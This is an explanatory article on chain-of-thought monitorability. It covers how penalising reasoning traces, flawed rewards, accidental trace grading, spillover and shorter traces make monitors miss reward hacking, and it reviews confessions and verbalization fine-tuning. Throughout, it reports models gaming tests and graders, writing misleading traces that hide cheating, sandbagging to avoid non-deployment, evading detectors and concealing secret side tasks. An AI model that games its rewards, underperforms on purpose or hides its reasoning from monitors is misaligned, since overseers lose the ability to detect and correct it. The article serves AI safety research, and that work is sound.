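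Conflicting rewards were also much harder for models to earn. The researchers think this is because language models have a strong tendency to write their reasoning openly, which training must first overcome. Some earlier studies may have found no harm from grading traces because their training was too weak to overcome this tendency.

The same trace reward can fall into different groups depending on the task. If a programming task has a loophole, the output reward conflicts with a penalty for talking about hacking. If the model can't cheat the tests, only a real solution earns the output reward, and the model can describe that solution without triggering the monitor. Fixing the loophole would remove the conflict, but nobody can expect to find every loophole in a complex task, and a developer who knew about them all would hardly need the penalty.

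### Misleading traces without a trace reward

The framework assumes that traces are transparent when training starts, and it mainly covers cases where the answer depends on reasoning in the trace. Within those limits, leaving the trace ungraded should keep it useful to a monitor. Two studies from 2026 found that this isn't always enough.

Yan and Hewitt (2026), in *Reward Misspecification Degrades Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, graded only the final output. They trained two copies of each model on the same prompts, one with a correct reward and one with a flawed reward that paid for something the prompt didn't ask for. A monitor then read the traces and judged whether the model was pursuing the stated task. These are averages over three open models, and the last column uses a version of g-mean² that allows for hacks the model would have committed anyway:

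| Task | What the flawed reward paid for | Hacking, correct reward | Hacking, flawed reward | Monitor's g-mean² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Write within a word limit | Exceeding the limit | 0% | 100% | 0.21 |
| Score two equally good responses | Favoring Google's Gemini over Anthropic's Claude | 0% | 98% | 0.02 |
| Solve a programming problem | Passing some tests but not all | 14% | 62% | 0.16 |

The monitor did worse than flagging traces by coin toss, which would score at least 0.25, because it cleared almost every trace and flagged only 18% of the hacks on average. In the first task, some models wrote up to three times the word limit after a trace that was mostly about staying within it.

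Anwar and colleagues found the same thing in two of their three tasks. In one, the model solved hard mathematics problems, but the grader also accepted any negative number. In the other, the model translated mathematical statements into the proof language Lean, and the grader checked only whether the result was valid code, so a meaningless statement could pass. With no penalty on the trace, the monitor's accuracy dropped sharply during training. The traces read like real attempts, often with correct intermediate steps, but the model then gave an answer that exploited the loophole. Adding the monitor's penalty slowed the growth of hacking in both tasks but made the traces even more misleading.

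Most of these hacks don't require written reasoning, which may explain the results. A model can exceed a word limit, prefer one company's responses or put a minus sign in front of a number without it. Training can reinforce such habits directly, and the model can go on discussing the prompt in its trace as it did before. Skipping every test in an unfamiliar software project takes more planning, and OpenAI's baseline agent did write its plans down. The two studies therefore show how much falls outside the DeepMind framework rather than contradicting it. A monitor that reads only traces is likely to miss simple hacks even if nobody has ever penalised the text.

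Yan and Hewitt also tested a partial remedy that doesn't require knowing the flaw in advance. They collected attempts that had earned high and low rewards during training, and had a language model guess what earned the high rewards. They kept the guess that most helped an untrained model earn the reward and added it to the training prompts. The models then discussed the real reward much more openly in their traces. In one trace from the programming task, the model mentioned the need "to produce buggy solution". Depending on the measure, g-mean² rose by an average of 0.24 or 0.42. The method makes the hacking easier to see but doesn't stop it, so someone still has to fix the reward.

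### Rewarding traces that predict the answer

Anwar and colleagues looked for a reward that would keep the trace connected to the answer even when a monitor's penalty was pushing them apart. They started from a limit on what any monitor can learn from a trace. Let δ be the accuracy that the best possible monitor gains by seeing the trace as well as the prompt. They prove that

0 ≤ δ ≤ √(2I)

where I is the amount of information that the trace adds about the property of interest, such as whether the answer is a hack. If I is 0.02, reading the trace can't improve the monitor's accuracy by more than √0.04, or 20 percentage points. If the trace adds no information about hacking, reading it doesn't help at all.

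Nobody can measure that quantity during training without knowing which answers are hacks. Anwar and colleagues therefore reward the information that the trace carries about the answer itself. The model makes 16 attempts at each question, and the bonus for an attempt is based on

log P(answer | its own trace) − log [average of P(answer | trace) over all the attempts]

Suppose the model makes four attempts, and the answer from one of them has a probability of 0.8 after its own trace and 0.2, 0.1 and 0.1 after the others. The average is 0.3, so the result is log(0.8/0.3), or about 0.98. If the model instead always answers −1 after a page of ordinary algebra, that answer is equally likely after any of the traces, and the result is zero. The model can earn the bonus only if its trace makes its own answer more likely than the other traces do.

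With both this bonus and the monitor's penalty, hacking disappeared during training in the programming task, never developed in the mathematics task, and fell but didn't stop in the Lean task. More information about the answer doesn't guarantee more information about hacking, since a trace could predict the answer perfectly in terms that a monitor fails to interpret.

The researchers also scored the final traces from 0 to 4 for legibility and for coverage, Emmons and colleagues' measure of how complete the written reasoning is. These are the coverage scores:

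| Training reward | Programming | Mathematics | Lean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task only | 0.81 | 2.13 | 0.98 |
| Task and monitor penalty | 1.67 | 3.27 | 0.97 |
| Task, monitor penalty and bonus | 2.60 | 3.33 | 2.47 |

Legibility was above 3.9 in every case, even for models whose traces had become seriously misleading. Coverage isn't a reliable warning either. In the programming and mathematics tasks, the monitor's penalty raised coverage even though it made the monitor less accurate. The same plausible reasoning that caused the monitor's errors may also have inflated the scores, which a language model assigned.

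The bonus may reduce accuracy. In a separate test on graduate-level science questions, a larger model, GPT-OSS-120B, was 81.6% accurate with the bonus and 91.4% with the task reward. But when the prompt also described the bonus, accuracy was 90.0% or 91.3%, depending on the wording. The 10-point loss is hard to interpret because it mostly disappeared when the prompt changed, and only repeated runs could establish whether the bonus lowers accuracy. Telling the model about the bonus also led it to repeat its answer in the trace more often. With one of the prompts, 55.1% of traces contained the answer at least twice, compared with 3.8% under the standard prompt, though the repetition did little to increase the bonus.

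### Checking behavior separately

A developer can compute the penalty from a model's internal activations, the numbers inside the network as it runs, instead of from its text. *The Obfuscation Atlas* (Taufeeque, Heimersheim and colleagues, 2026) found that this kind of training can leave a model honest or lead it to evade the detector that computes the penalty. A strong enough penalty can produce honest models if the training also limits how far the model may drift from its original behavior.

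A low monitor score after training is poor evidence that a penalty worked, whichever signal the developer penalizes. Zhou and Tao (2026), in *A Near-Zero Monitor Readout Is Not Evidence of Behavioral Control*, trained Llama-3.1-8B on programming problems with one visible test and several hidden ones. Their penalty depended on how early in the trace the model settled on its final answer, because the most common hack in this setting was available from the start. They tried two versions of the penalty, and before training both could distinguish hacks from honest solutions moderately well, with AUCs of about 0.75 and 0.73.

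Zhou and Tao trained three models with each version of the penalty, changing only the random starting point. At the end, the median suspicion score was exactly zero in all six runs. In three of them, between 9% and 16% of the answers passed the visible test but failed a hidden one. In the other three, the share was between 88% and 94%, compared with 98% in a run with no penalty. The monitor's score did not show which runs had gone wrong, and for one version of the penalty, the run with the most hacking had the lowest average score.

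Zhou and Tao could tell the runs apart because they had hidden tests that were not used in training. A developer without such tests could have people examine a small sample of answers. In 20 answers from each run, they would expect to find about 2 or 3 hacks in the better runs and 18 or 19 in the worse ones, provided they could recognize a hack. Rewarding a model for admitting misconduct might also provide evidence, but those admissions would need the same kind of check.

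## Released models whose reasoning was graded by accident

OpenAI deliberately penalized a coding agent's traces as an experiment. In 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI each disclosed that it had unintentionally shown reasoning traces to graders while training models it later released.

### Exposed traces at Anthropic

Anthropic reported in April 2026 that a technical error had given its reward code access to the reasoning traces in about 8% of Claude Mythos Preview's attempts during reinforcement learning. The error affected only three kinds of task: operating a computer through its graphical interface, office work, and a small set of science and engineering problems. It also affected Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, though the 8% figure is for Mythos Preview alone.

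A grader that receives a trace doesn't necessarily use it. A program that only checks whether the final number is right gives the same score whatever the trace contains. But in some cases the traces went to a preference model, which is trained to score text the way a person would, and the contents of a trace could easily affect that score.

In August, Anthropic published new estimates covering more models. The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, quotes them:

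| Model | Training attempts with an exposed trace |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.2% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 5.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 1.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.27% |
| Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | 2.7% |

These figures are lower bounds, so the drop from 8% to 5.1% for Mythos Preview doesn't necessarily mean that exposure fell. Anthropic acknowledges that it several times believed it had removed almost every source of exposure, only to find more. It aims to bring the share below 0.1% with new controls, according to a news report on Webull.

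*Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes*, an article from the AI safety nonprofit Redwood Research, describes two earlier incidents in which graders saw a model's chain of thought (CoT). This happened with Claude Opus 4, apparently because Anthropic had not made clear to its staff whether to avoid it. A separate error later exposed fewer than 0.01% of Opus 4.6's reasoning traces, mostly near the end of training.

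Redwood argues that someone could easily have found the 8% error by reading exactly what the reward code received in 100 random attempts. If 8% of attempts are exposed, the chance that all 100 look clean is 0.92¹⁰⁰, or about 1 in 4,000. Redwood thinks a few hours of this would have caught the problem in Opus 4.6, before Anthropic trained Mythos Preview. The August estimates make that less certain, because at a rate of 0.2%, a sample of 100 would include an exposed attempt only 18% of the time.

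An automatic test can cover far more attempts. It takes a finished attempt, changes only the trace, and checks whether the reward changes. Redwood guesses that a fairly reliable process would take one person a couple of weeks to set up, which is tiny compared with other monitorability taxes.

### OpenAI's evidence that little changed

The same article praised OpenAI for apparently keeping its traces out of training. Soon afterwards, OpenAI built an automatic detector for trace grading, ran it on past training runs, and found that graders had received the traces of several recent models, including GPT-5.4 Thinking and GPT-5.4 Instant. For GPT-5.4 Thinking, the affected grader scored 1.5% of the attempts. OpenAI says it aims to avoid putting strong optimization pressure on traces, so it had to determine whether this much exposure had done any damage.

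OpenAI showed Redwood Research an early draft of its findings and revised it after criticism. Redwood's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”*, published in May 2026, sets out and assesses the evidence.

OpenAI first compared a grader that could see the trace with one that couldn't. They agreed about as often as two graders without the trace whose instructions differed slightly, so seeing the trace made no more measurable difference than rewording the grader's prompt.

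OpenAI then checked the models' monitorability scores, which come from the tests that use g-mean², and found that they stayed fairly constant through the affected stages of training. It also reran the training of GPT-5.4 Instant, though not GPT-5.4 Thinking, and found no effect on the score. The rerun is its most direct evidence because it comes closest to a matched comparison.

Finally, OpenAI deliberately applied pressure to reasoning traces to see how much it takes to change them. In all but one of these experiments, the pressure affected more samples than it had in any released model, and the properties OpenAI measured, such as how confident the trace sounded, did not change substantially.

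Redwood mostly agrees with OpenAI's conclusion. Its reviewer estimates that the evidence removes 80% of the extra concern about deploying these models that news of the accident would otherwise have caused. The results rule out a large and obvious effect, which had been a real possibility, and most of the remaining concern is about a small one.

### What an average score can miss

Redwood describes a hypothetical case in which the model writes in its trace, in 0.1% of the affected attempts, that it wants power for itself. The grader lowers the reward in those cases and otherwise ignores the trace. During training, the model stops writing such things but changes in no other way.

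The affected share of attempts is 1.5% × 0.1% = 0.0015%, or 1.5 in every 100,000. (The review's figure is ten times larger, apparently by mistake.) Frontier training runs are so large that even this share includes many attempts. Redwood guesses that this run might have used ten trillion tokens, and 0.0015% of that is 150 million tokens. If an average attempt took 10,000 tokens, the run would contain a billion attempts, and the model would have lost reward for such a statement about 15,000 times. Nothing in the example rewards the model for making the statement, so no training pressure offsets these penalties.

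The size of the run is a commercial secret. Redwood considers it plausible that even the tiny affected fraction involved more reinforcement learning than almost any published study of how reasoning traces degrade. Redwood used the larger figure for that comparison, so it is weaker than Redwood suggests, though it may still hold.

A monitorability score would be very unlikely to show the loss. The monitor in the earlier example flags 80% of bad cases and has a g-mean² of 0.72. If it misses one more bad case in every thousand because the revealing sentence is gone, it flags 79.9%, and the score falls to 0.719. With 1,000 bad cases in the test, chance alone typically moves the share flagged by more than a percentage point. The test may also contain no situation in which the model would have written the sentence.

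A targeted search would do much better. It should find about 10 such statements in 10,000 traces from before the affected stage, so finding none in 10,000 traces from afterwards would be unlikely to be luck. But it's hard to know what to search for. OpenAI's staff may well have read enough traces to notice if a model talked about seizing power once in every thousand attempts. They told Redwood that they thought the scenario unlikely but couldn't share why. They might not have noticed if milder statements had disappeared.

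OpenAI's comparison of graders could also miss a small effect. Redwood points out that two graders with differently worded prompts might disagree on 3% of attempts anyway, so the comparison couldn't rule out an additional 1% caused by the trace. Redwood would have liked OpenAI to average the difference in reward between graders with and without the trace over many prompt wordings, then divide it by the normal spread of rewards. Averaging would mostly cancel out differences due to wording and leave any consistent penalty for certain traces.

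That figure would also allow a rough estimate of the total pressure. Redwood's working assumption is that if the effect of the trace is one ten-thousandth the size of the normal spread, a billion attempts would change the traces about as much as 100,000 attempts in which the trace decided the entire reward. The reviewer knows of no strong evidence against this simple scaling but offers little support for it.

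OpenAI's deliberate experiments answer part of this by showing how much training pressure certain properties of a trace can withstand. Training may affect how confident traces sound and how often they contain very rare admissions of a bad motive at quite different speeds, and Redwood would like OpenAI to repeat the experiments on those admissions.

Redwood estimates a chance of about 3% that the accident suppressed such statements. If it did, a monitor would probably still catch the model planning a harmful action in its trace. But the developer would lose an early sign that the model had bad goals, and the model might still do harm in ways it didn't need to write about.

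These estimates also depend on trusting OpenAI. The review calls the published evidence "absolutely not convincing" to a reader who assumes the company chose what to report in order to reassure people.

### Mixed signs in Claude Mythos Preview

At least 5.1% of Mythos Preview's training attempts exposed their reasoning traces to grading, over three times the share for GPT-5.4 Thinking. Anthropic was also less confident than OpenAI that the exposure had no effect. In April it wrote that it didn't know whether the error had significantly affected the model's reasoning, and that some effect on the model's ability to keep secrets was plausible.

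Its tests of that ability gave mixed results. In SHADE-Arena, a model has to complete a secret side task without being detected. Earlier Claude models succeeded about 0% of the time when they wrote long traces, and Mythos Preview succeeded about 3.8%. But in a test where another AI model tried to extract a secret password over a long conversation, Mythos Preview did worse than Opus 4.6, which had far less of its reasoning exposed.

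Anthropic also replaced the model's traces with paraphrases and found that it solved mathematics problems just as well. This is good evidence that, at least in mathematics, the wording of the traces didn't contain a hidden code. The test can't show whether the traces left something out.

According to thezvi's paraphrase, Anthropic's August report was more pessimistic, concluding that the exposure had substantially damaged the monitorability of Mythos Preview's traces, as the SHADE-Arena result reflected, though there was no evidence that the traces had become less faithful. The SHADE-Arena result alone would be weak evidence of that damage, because Mythos Preview is much more capable than its predecessors, and greater skill could also explain a rise from 0% to 3.8%. Only a comparison with a copy trained without the error could separate the two explanations.

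Harder tasks are somewhat less worrying. Mythos Preview can solve much longer mathematics problems with a trace than without one, so it still depends on writing when a problem takes many steps. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research expects training against traces to affect mostly what a model doesn't need to write, which would include a passing remark about its motives.

### Spillover from training on answers

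Hiding the reasoning trace from every grader would not remove all training pressure on it, because training on a model's answers can also change its traces. Redwood Research thinks this effect, called spillover, may well matter more than the accidental grading did.

Spillover can happen because reinforcement learning normally makes a whole attempt more or less likely, including the trace. Suppose a grader sees only final answers and gives each one a point unless it mentions a loophole in the tests. If the trace discusses the loophole, the answer also mentions it 40% of the time; otherwise, it does so 4% of the time. The average rewards are then 0.60 and 0.96, so training favors traces that leave the loophole out, even though the grader never saw a trace. The numbers are invented, but the effect requires only that a model tend to repeat its reasoning in its answer.

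Spillover is also likely when a model doesn't clearly separate thinking from answering. Anthropic reports that Mythos Preview occasionally writes text that looks like reasoning in its messages to users. Graders score those messages, so the model may learn a more user-friendly way of thinking aloud and use it in its reasoning traces too. Anthropic suggests this could make the model less likely to mention secrets in them.

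Greenblatt believes that Claude models put significantly less of their reasoning into their traces than OpenAI's models do. He guesses that this is largely due to pressure from Anthropic's training, and that spillover is a likely source of that pressure and the accidents a minor one. Comparing the two companies' traces can't confirm this because their models differ in too many ways. The studies of flawed output rewards in the previous section don't resolve the question either, because most of the hacks in them needed no written reasoning.

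### Traces inherited from earlier models

A new model may also learn its style of reasoning from an old one. Before reinforcement learning, Anthropic trained Mythos Preview to imitate transcripts from earlier Claude models, including their reasoning traces. Those models had imitated still earlier ones, going back to models whose training gave them some incentive to keep harmful content out of their reasoning. Redwood Research notes that OpenAI also sometimes trains models on their predecessors' outputs.

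A developer can add to the problem when choosing which transcripts to train a new model on. Anthropic discloses that it ran some of these transcripts through filters that could read the reasoning traces. It doesn't describe the filters in detail, but a hypothetical example shows the risk. If 100 of 1,000 transcripts contain cheating, and 60 of those include an admission in the trace, a filter that discards every transcript with an admission leaves 940, of which 40 contain cheating. The share of transcripts with cheating falls from 10% to 4.3%, but none of the remaining examples include an admission in the trace.

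Training a model to imitate old traces might make its own less revealing, even if the old ones were honest. A commenter on Redwood Research's review suggests that the model could learn that its reasoning should look presentable, then keep that style when it reasons about something worse. They are unsure how much this matters in practice, partly because a model trained without such examples would probably start from the style of its ordinary answers, which may be no more candid.

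The effects of accidental grading are harder to undo if later models inherit them. If the error in Mythos Preview's training did suppress some kinds of statement, a successor trained on its transcripts could learn to omit them too, even if no grader ever sees the successor's own reasoning traces.

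## Training models to report what influenced their answers

Developers can also train a model to mention what influenced its answer. Verbalization fine-tuning trains the model to do this in its reasoning trace, while OpenAI's confessions method trains it to add a report after the answer. Both methods are responses to evidence that reasoning models often omit these influences.

### The hint test

Anthropic's 2025 study *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* used hints to measure how often models omit influences on their answers from their reasoning traces. A model answers a multiple-choice question twice, once without a hint and once with one, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favors option A. If the model switches to A, the hint probably caused the switch, and a judge model checks whether the model acknowledged the hint in its trace. Other hints included grading code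 that contained the answer and a message telling the model it had gained unauthorized access to a system.

*Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) reports that Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hints that changed its answer 25% of the time, and DeepSeek-R1 did so 39% of the time. Reasoning traces that omitted the hint tended to be longer than those that mentioned it, so the models weren't leaving it out to save space. Reinforcement learning on final answers alone raised the rate modestly before it leveled off. A model that learned during training to exploit hints for reward mentioned them less than 2% of the time.

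Later studies found higher faithfulness rates, partly because they measured them differently. Young tested 12 open models on 498 questions and found rates from 39.7% to 89.9%. R1 scored 74.8%, almost twice Anthropic's figure, though Young's hints were more explicit. Redwood Research tested 30 models and couldn't reproduce Anthropic's R1 result either. R1's traces seemed much more faithful when Claude Opus 4.8 judged them, but the older Claude 3 Opus gave the same traces a figure close to Anthropic's, and nobody has established which judge is right.

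Models also acknowledge some kinds of hint more often than others. In Young's tests, they acknowledged 79.4% of the hints that claimed to come from unauthorized access, but only 35.5% of those that claimed the model had given the same answer before. A keyword search found references to the hint in about 87.5% of the traces but only 28.6% of the final answers that users see. For GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93% and 0%.

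Anthropic had reported that the test no longer worked on its newer models because they hardly used the hints, but Redwood found that every Claude model it tested still followed some of them. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 models followed incorrect hints fairly often and rarely mentioned them, whereas GPT-5 had been fairly faithful. OpenAI releases only summaries of these models' reasoning, so the decline in faithfulness could be due to the models or to how their reasoning is summarized.

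All 30 models acknowledged incorrect hints more often than correct ones, by a median of 34 percentage points. Part of this gap is an artifact of how Redwood chose the questions. Redwood gave correct hints only on questions that the model had first answered wrongly, but the model answered about 41% of these correctly without a hint in at least one of five attempts. A model that solves such a question by itself on its second try looks as if it followed the hint without acknowledging it. Without those questions, the gap was 19 points.

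### Verbalization fine-tuning

Turpin, Arditi and colleagues (2025), in *Teaching Models to Verbalize Reward Hacking in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, tried to make a model admit the influence of hints, which they call cues, before reinforcement learning rewarded it for exploiting them. They trained Llama 3.1 8B in three steps:

1. They collected questions on which a cue had changed the model's answer without the trace mentioning it. Claude 4 Sonnet then edited the model's ordinary reasoning on each question so that it gave the cue as the reason for choosing the cued answer.
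2. They trained the model to imitate the edited traces. This step used only two kinds of cue: a black square beside an option, and a wrong first answer that they had forced the model to give.
3. They applied reinforcement learning with a flawed reward and seven kinds of cue. On 90% of the questions, a cue pointed to a wrong answer, and the model earned the reward by choosing it.

Turpin and colleagues compared this model with an untreated one and with a debiased one, which had learned to ignore cues before the same reinforcement learning. These are the results for the five cues left out of step 2:

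| Preparation | Influence admitted before reinforcement learning | Influence admitted afterwards | Answers that followed the cue afterwards | Undetected exploitation afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 8% | 11% | Over 99% | 88% |
| Debiasing | 4% | 1% | Over 99% | 99% |
| Verbalization fine-tuning | 43% | 94% | Over 99% | 6% |

The last column is the share of answers that followed the cue multiplied by the share of those answers with no admission of this in the trace. For the fine-tuned model, that is about 0.99 × 0.06, or 6%.

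After reinforcement learning, all three models exploited cues almost every time, so verbalization fine-tuning made the exploitation visible but didn't reduce it. Before reinforcement learning, verbalization fine-tuning had made the model slightly more likely to follow cues. Debiasing had cut the share of answers that followed a cue from 10% to 2.5%, but that reduction disappeared once following cues earned a reward.

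During reinforcement learning, the fine-tuned model became more than twice as likely to admit using the cue, even though the reward depended only on the final answer. A likely reason is that writing about the cue helps the model choose the cued answer, which is rewarded. In a made-up example, 10 of 100 attempts mention the cue and 9 of those reach the cued answer, while only 9 of the other 90 do. Half of the rewarded attempts then mention the cue, compared with a tenth of all attempts, so training makes mentioning it more common.

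Turpin and colleagues warn that teaching a model to discuss hacks may also help it find some it would otherwise have missed. This risk applies to harder tasks, where the model can't carry out a hack without reasoning about it.

Verbalization fine-tuning had little effect on accuracy. On questions without a cue, accuracy fell from 73% to 70% after fine-tuning. After reinforcement learning, accuracy was about 63% for the fine-tuned model and 65% for the model without fine-tuning, a difference that could be due to chance in a test of 1,000 questions. Most of the total decline came from training on the flawed reward.

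The admissions became less informative as training went on. By the end, the model admitted a cue's influence almost every time. This was usually correct, because cues determined nearly every answer, but readers couldn't use the admissions to identify which answers to distrust. Turpin and colleagues measured how informative the admissions were with balanced accuracy, the average of the share of influenced answers that came with an admission and the share of uninfluenced answers that didn't. Balanced accuracy peaked at 77% during reinforcement learning and ended at 57%, close to the 50% expected from guessing. The model also tended to stop explaining which answer it would have given without the cue.

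### Confessions and their separate reward

OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes a method that leaves the reasoning trace alone. After a version of GPT-5 Thinking answers, a system message prompts it to write a report called a confession. The confession lists the instructions the answer should have followed, assesses whether the answer followed them, and notes any uncertainties. A separate reward model scores the confession for honesty.

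In one example, the user wanted a letter whose sentences alternated between 12 and 18 words. The model wrote "(12)" or "(18)" after each sentence, regardless of its actual length, which could trick a grader that was bad at counting. In its confession, the model reported that it had not met the word counts.

The confession's score never affects the reward for the answer. Suppose cheating on a task earns 1 point and an honest confession earns another. A model that cheats and admits it gets 2 points, and one that cheats and denies it gets 1, so the reward favors admitting it. If admitting it took away the point for the answer, both would get 1 point and the reward would no longer favor admitting it.

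The separation is also meant to leave the main behavior unchanged. A model that fails honestly and reports it gets 1 point, so cheating still earns 1 point more than honest failure, as it would without confessions. The method therefore avoids the pressure to hide misconduct that penalizing a trace creates, but it doesn't discourage the misconduct itself.

Separate rewards can't guarantee that the answers stay the same, because the same weights produce the answer and the confession. *Split Personality Training* (2026) points out that training a model to confess could therefore reduce its performance on the main task. Its own method trains honest reporting into an adapter, a small set of additional weights that is switched off while the model writes its answer, so training the adapter can't change the answers. OpenAI trained a control model without confessions, but its announcement doesn't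 report whether the two models' answers differed.

### How often the model confessed

In tests designed to provoke misconduct, the model broke its instructions and then failed to confess in an average of 4.4% of cases. OpenAI describes this as a share of all cases, including those without misconduct, so the share of misconduct left unconfessed depends on how often the model misbehaved. It would be about 9% if the model misbehaved in half the cases, and 44% if it misbehaved in a tenth. OpenAI attributes almost all the missed confessions to confusion, either because the instructions were ambiguous or because the model didn't realize it had made a mistake.

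OpenAI also trained a model on the word-count task with a weak judge scoring both its answers and its confessions. The model learned to trick the judge with its answers, but its confessions became more honest, until it admitted nearly every failure.

Barak, Wu and colleagues (2026) explain in *Why We Are Excited About Confessions* why the same judge could have opposite effects. If a programmer model has a 10% chance of passing the tests honestly and a 50% chance of passing by a trick, the trick earns more reward on average. In the confession, a false denial might also succeed 50% of the time. But a model that has cheated can easily show how it did so, and the judge has only one specific claim to check. If the judge accepts true admissions more than 50% of the time, admitting the trick earns more than denying it.

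They also compared confessions before and after training. When the model had misbehaved, training mainly made it more likely to admit that it had failed to follow an instruction, rather than report being unsure. This may be a gain in thoroughness more than in honesty, since a model that reports being unsure isn't necessarily lying.

The model seemed to get worse on a test of sandbagging, or deliberate underperformance, in which it learned that its developers would not deploy it if it scored above 50%. In most of the apparent misses, it admitted submitting wrong answers but didn't explicitly say it did so to avoid exceeding the threshold.

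### A changed trace or a later report

Verbalization fine-tuning changes the written reasoning that the model uses to reach its answer, so it can change the answer too. An overseer who reads that reasoning may be able to stop a harmful action before the model takes it. A confession comes after the answer and can't change it, but by then it is too late to stop the action. Confessions don't depend on readable reasoning, and OpenAI found that they still worked when the model answered without writing any.

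Confessions are less suited to showing what influenced an answer. When Barak and colleagues gave a monitor confessions instead of traces on the g-mean² tests, it often scored worse, though in some cases it scored better. Many of those tests check whether a hint affected the answer, while a confession mainly lists the instructions the model broke. A model that followed a professor's hint may not have broken any instructions. A trace can also reveal a problem that nobody thought to ask about.

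### Whether the honesty carries over

A model trained to report on itself may learn a habit that works only on examples like those in its training, and so fail to report a new kind of misconduct. In *Loss of Oversight*, Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues (2026) interviewed 25 experts for the UK AI Security Institute. Many thought that methods like confessions could become central to oversight with enough work, but they disagreed about whether the training would carry over to real use. Verbalization fine-tuning worked on new cues, but these were fairly similar to the two used in training.

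Self-report fine-tuning produced a more impressive transfer. In *Spilling the Beans*, Li, Phuong and Tan (2026) trained models to make occasional factual mistakes and admit them when asked. The models then also admitted hidden objectives under questioning. They report that this questioning detected hidden objectives with an F1 of 0.98, compared with zero for the original model, which lied.

The training also changed the behavior that the models were supposed to report. Chaurasia, Tan and Li (2026) tested GPT-4.1 on factual questions that it had originally answered correctly. After training on wrong answers that it would never have given on its own, the model got 48% of the questions wrong, compared with 9% for the untrained model. Training on the model's own mistakes kept the error rate at 11%, but the honesty transferred much less well. When a prompt told the models to conceal a mistake,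 the model trained on answers it would never have given confessed 48 percentage points more often after wrong answers than after right ones. For the model trained on its own mistakes, the difference was 5 points, no better than without training.

The two versions learned from the same questions in the same format, so the extra errors probably came from imitating invented wrong answers rather than from learning to admit them. Verbalization fine-tuning also has the model imitate traces that end in wrong answers, which may be why it slightly increased cue-following. Confession training doesn't give the model any answers to imitate. But Chaurasia and colleagues tested only one model, mostly with a single training run of each kind, and don't know why the invented mistakes worked better.

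Hopkins, Khullar and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-Tuned Lie Detectors Failed to Generalize*, give stronger evidence that training teaches a narrow habit. They trained Gemma 3 models to answer "Did you lie?" about their own earlier statements. The AUC rose from 0.60 to 0.95 for the kinds of lie included in training but was only 0.70 to 0.75 for other kinds, barely better than prompting without training. Success depended on how closely a lie resembled the training examples on the surface. For example, training on denials of one ability helped with denials of another, but training on factual lies didn't help with role-play.

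Hopkins and colleagues suggest that a model may sometimes be unable to report what caused its answer. If the model chooses an option because of a star beside it, then works out an explanation from the question alone, the part that produces the explanation may have no information about the star's influence. Training the model to be honest wouldn't supply that information. They didn't look inside the models to test this. Some of the labels may also be wrong, because lies are hard to distinguish from confusion or from beliefs that change with the context.

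Confessions may also become less reliable as models improve. A reader's reply, *Being honest in confessions is the path of least resistance*, points out that falsely reporting no problems is as hard to check as the original answer. In Barak and colleagues' example, honesty earned more because a denial succeeded only half the time. If a model can tell that the judge will miss a flaw, its denial might succeed 95% of the time and earn more than an admission that the judge accepts 90% of the time.

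A model might also be honest only when it expects honesty to be rewarded. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026) tested this on models from OpenAI's o3 line by giving them different beliefs about what the grader rewarded. A version from late in reinforcement learning broke promises 9% of the time when it believed the grader rewarded honesty, but much more often when it believed the grader rewarded finishing the task. An earlier version showed only a small difference. A request for a confession makes it clear that honesty will be rewarded, so a model like the later version could confess reliably in tests and still deceive users in its ordinary answers.

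## GPT-6 Astra and reasoning that leaves less text

A model can mention an influence in its reasoning trace only if it writes a trace. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, released on September 3, 2026, often writes much shorter traces than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and sometimes writes none. This saves users time and money, since they wait and pay for every token of reasoning, but it leaves a monitor with less evidence.

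### Shorter traces and weaker evidence

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports a substantial decrease in monitorability compared with earlier models. OpenAI ran Guan and colleagues' tests with GPT-5.6 Sol as the monitor and scored them with g-mean². At most trace lengths, the monitor did worse on Astra than on Sol, both when it read only traces and when it saw traces and actions together. It did better on Astra only when it saw just the actions and final answers.

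Most of the drop comes from short traces that leave out the evidence or state it weakly. At medium reasoning effort, Astra's traces were substantially shorter than Sol's, and more of them were empty or nearly empty. When OpenAI compared long traces of equal length, much of the gap closed.

In two tests, the gap didn't close. One test uses health questions to check whether a patient's opinion affects the answer. The opinion shifted Astra's answers, but the traces contained an "independent-looking rationale", so a reader would conclude that the opinion had played no part. However, Astra's final answers mentioned the opinion more often than Sol's did. Astra would therefore seem more faithful than Sol to someone who read only the answers, but less faithful to someone who read only the traces.

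The wording of the traces also changed. On coding tasks that encourage cheating, Sol tended to write openly that it was bypassing the constraint, while Astra often described its workaround as normal code modularization. OpenAI doesn't take this as proof of deliberate concealment, but the change made the traces harder to monitor.

OpenAI released Astra anyway, because the model respected safety restrictions more often than Sol in the company's alignment tests. But some of OpenAI's other safety results depend on the traces. For example, it counts how often a model reasons about how it will be graded, but it can count only the cases where the model writes this down. A model that writes less could look better on that count without behaving better.

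### What Astra can solve without writing

OpenAI also tested Astra with its reasoning switched off. The model could do far more than earlier ones, even on tasks that require an immediate number, where a model cannot write out intermediate steps in its answer. OpenAI does not currently plan to offer this mode to users.

In December 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) measured the change by how hard a problem each model could solve without written working. It expressed difficulty as the time a student who is strong at competition mathematics would need. *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), an article on the Chinese news site 凤凰网, reports that Astra solved problems that would take such a student about 40 minutes. The limit for the models AISI had tested before was about 6 minutes.

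Estimates like these usually give a time horizon, the time a human would need for problems that the model solves half the time. Suppose a model solves 80% of ten-minute problems, 50% of 40-minute problems and 25% of two-hour problems. Its time horizon is 40 minutes, although it fails on some shorter problems and solves some much longer ones.

In September, AISI had estimated 30.9 minutes for Astra and 3.6 for Sol, and warned that Astra's figure might be too high because of contamination. If some of the problems were in Astra's training data, the model could have memorized the answers and given them without working them out. The December estimate has the same weakness if AISI reused those problems.

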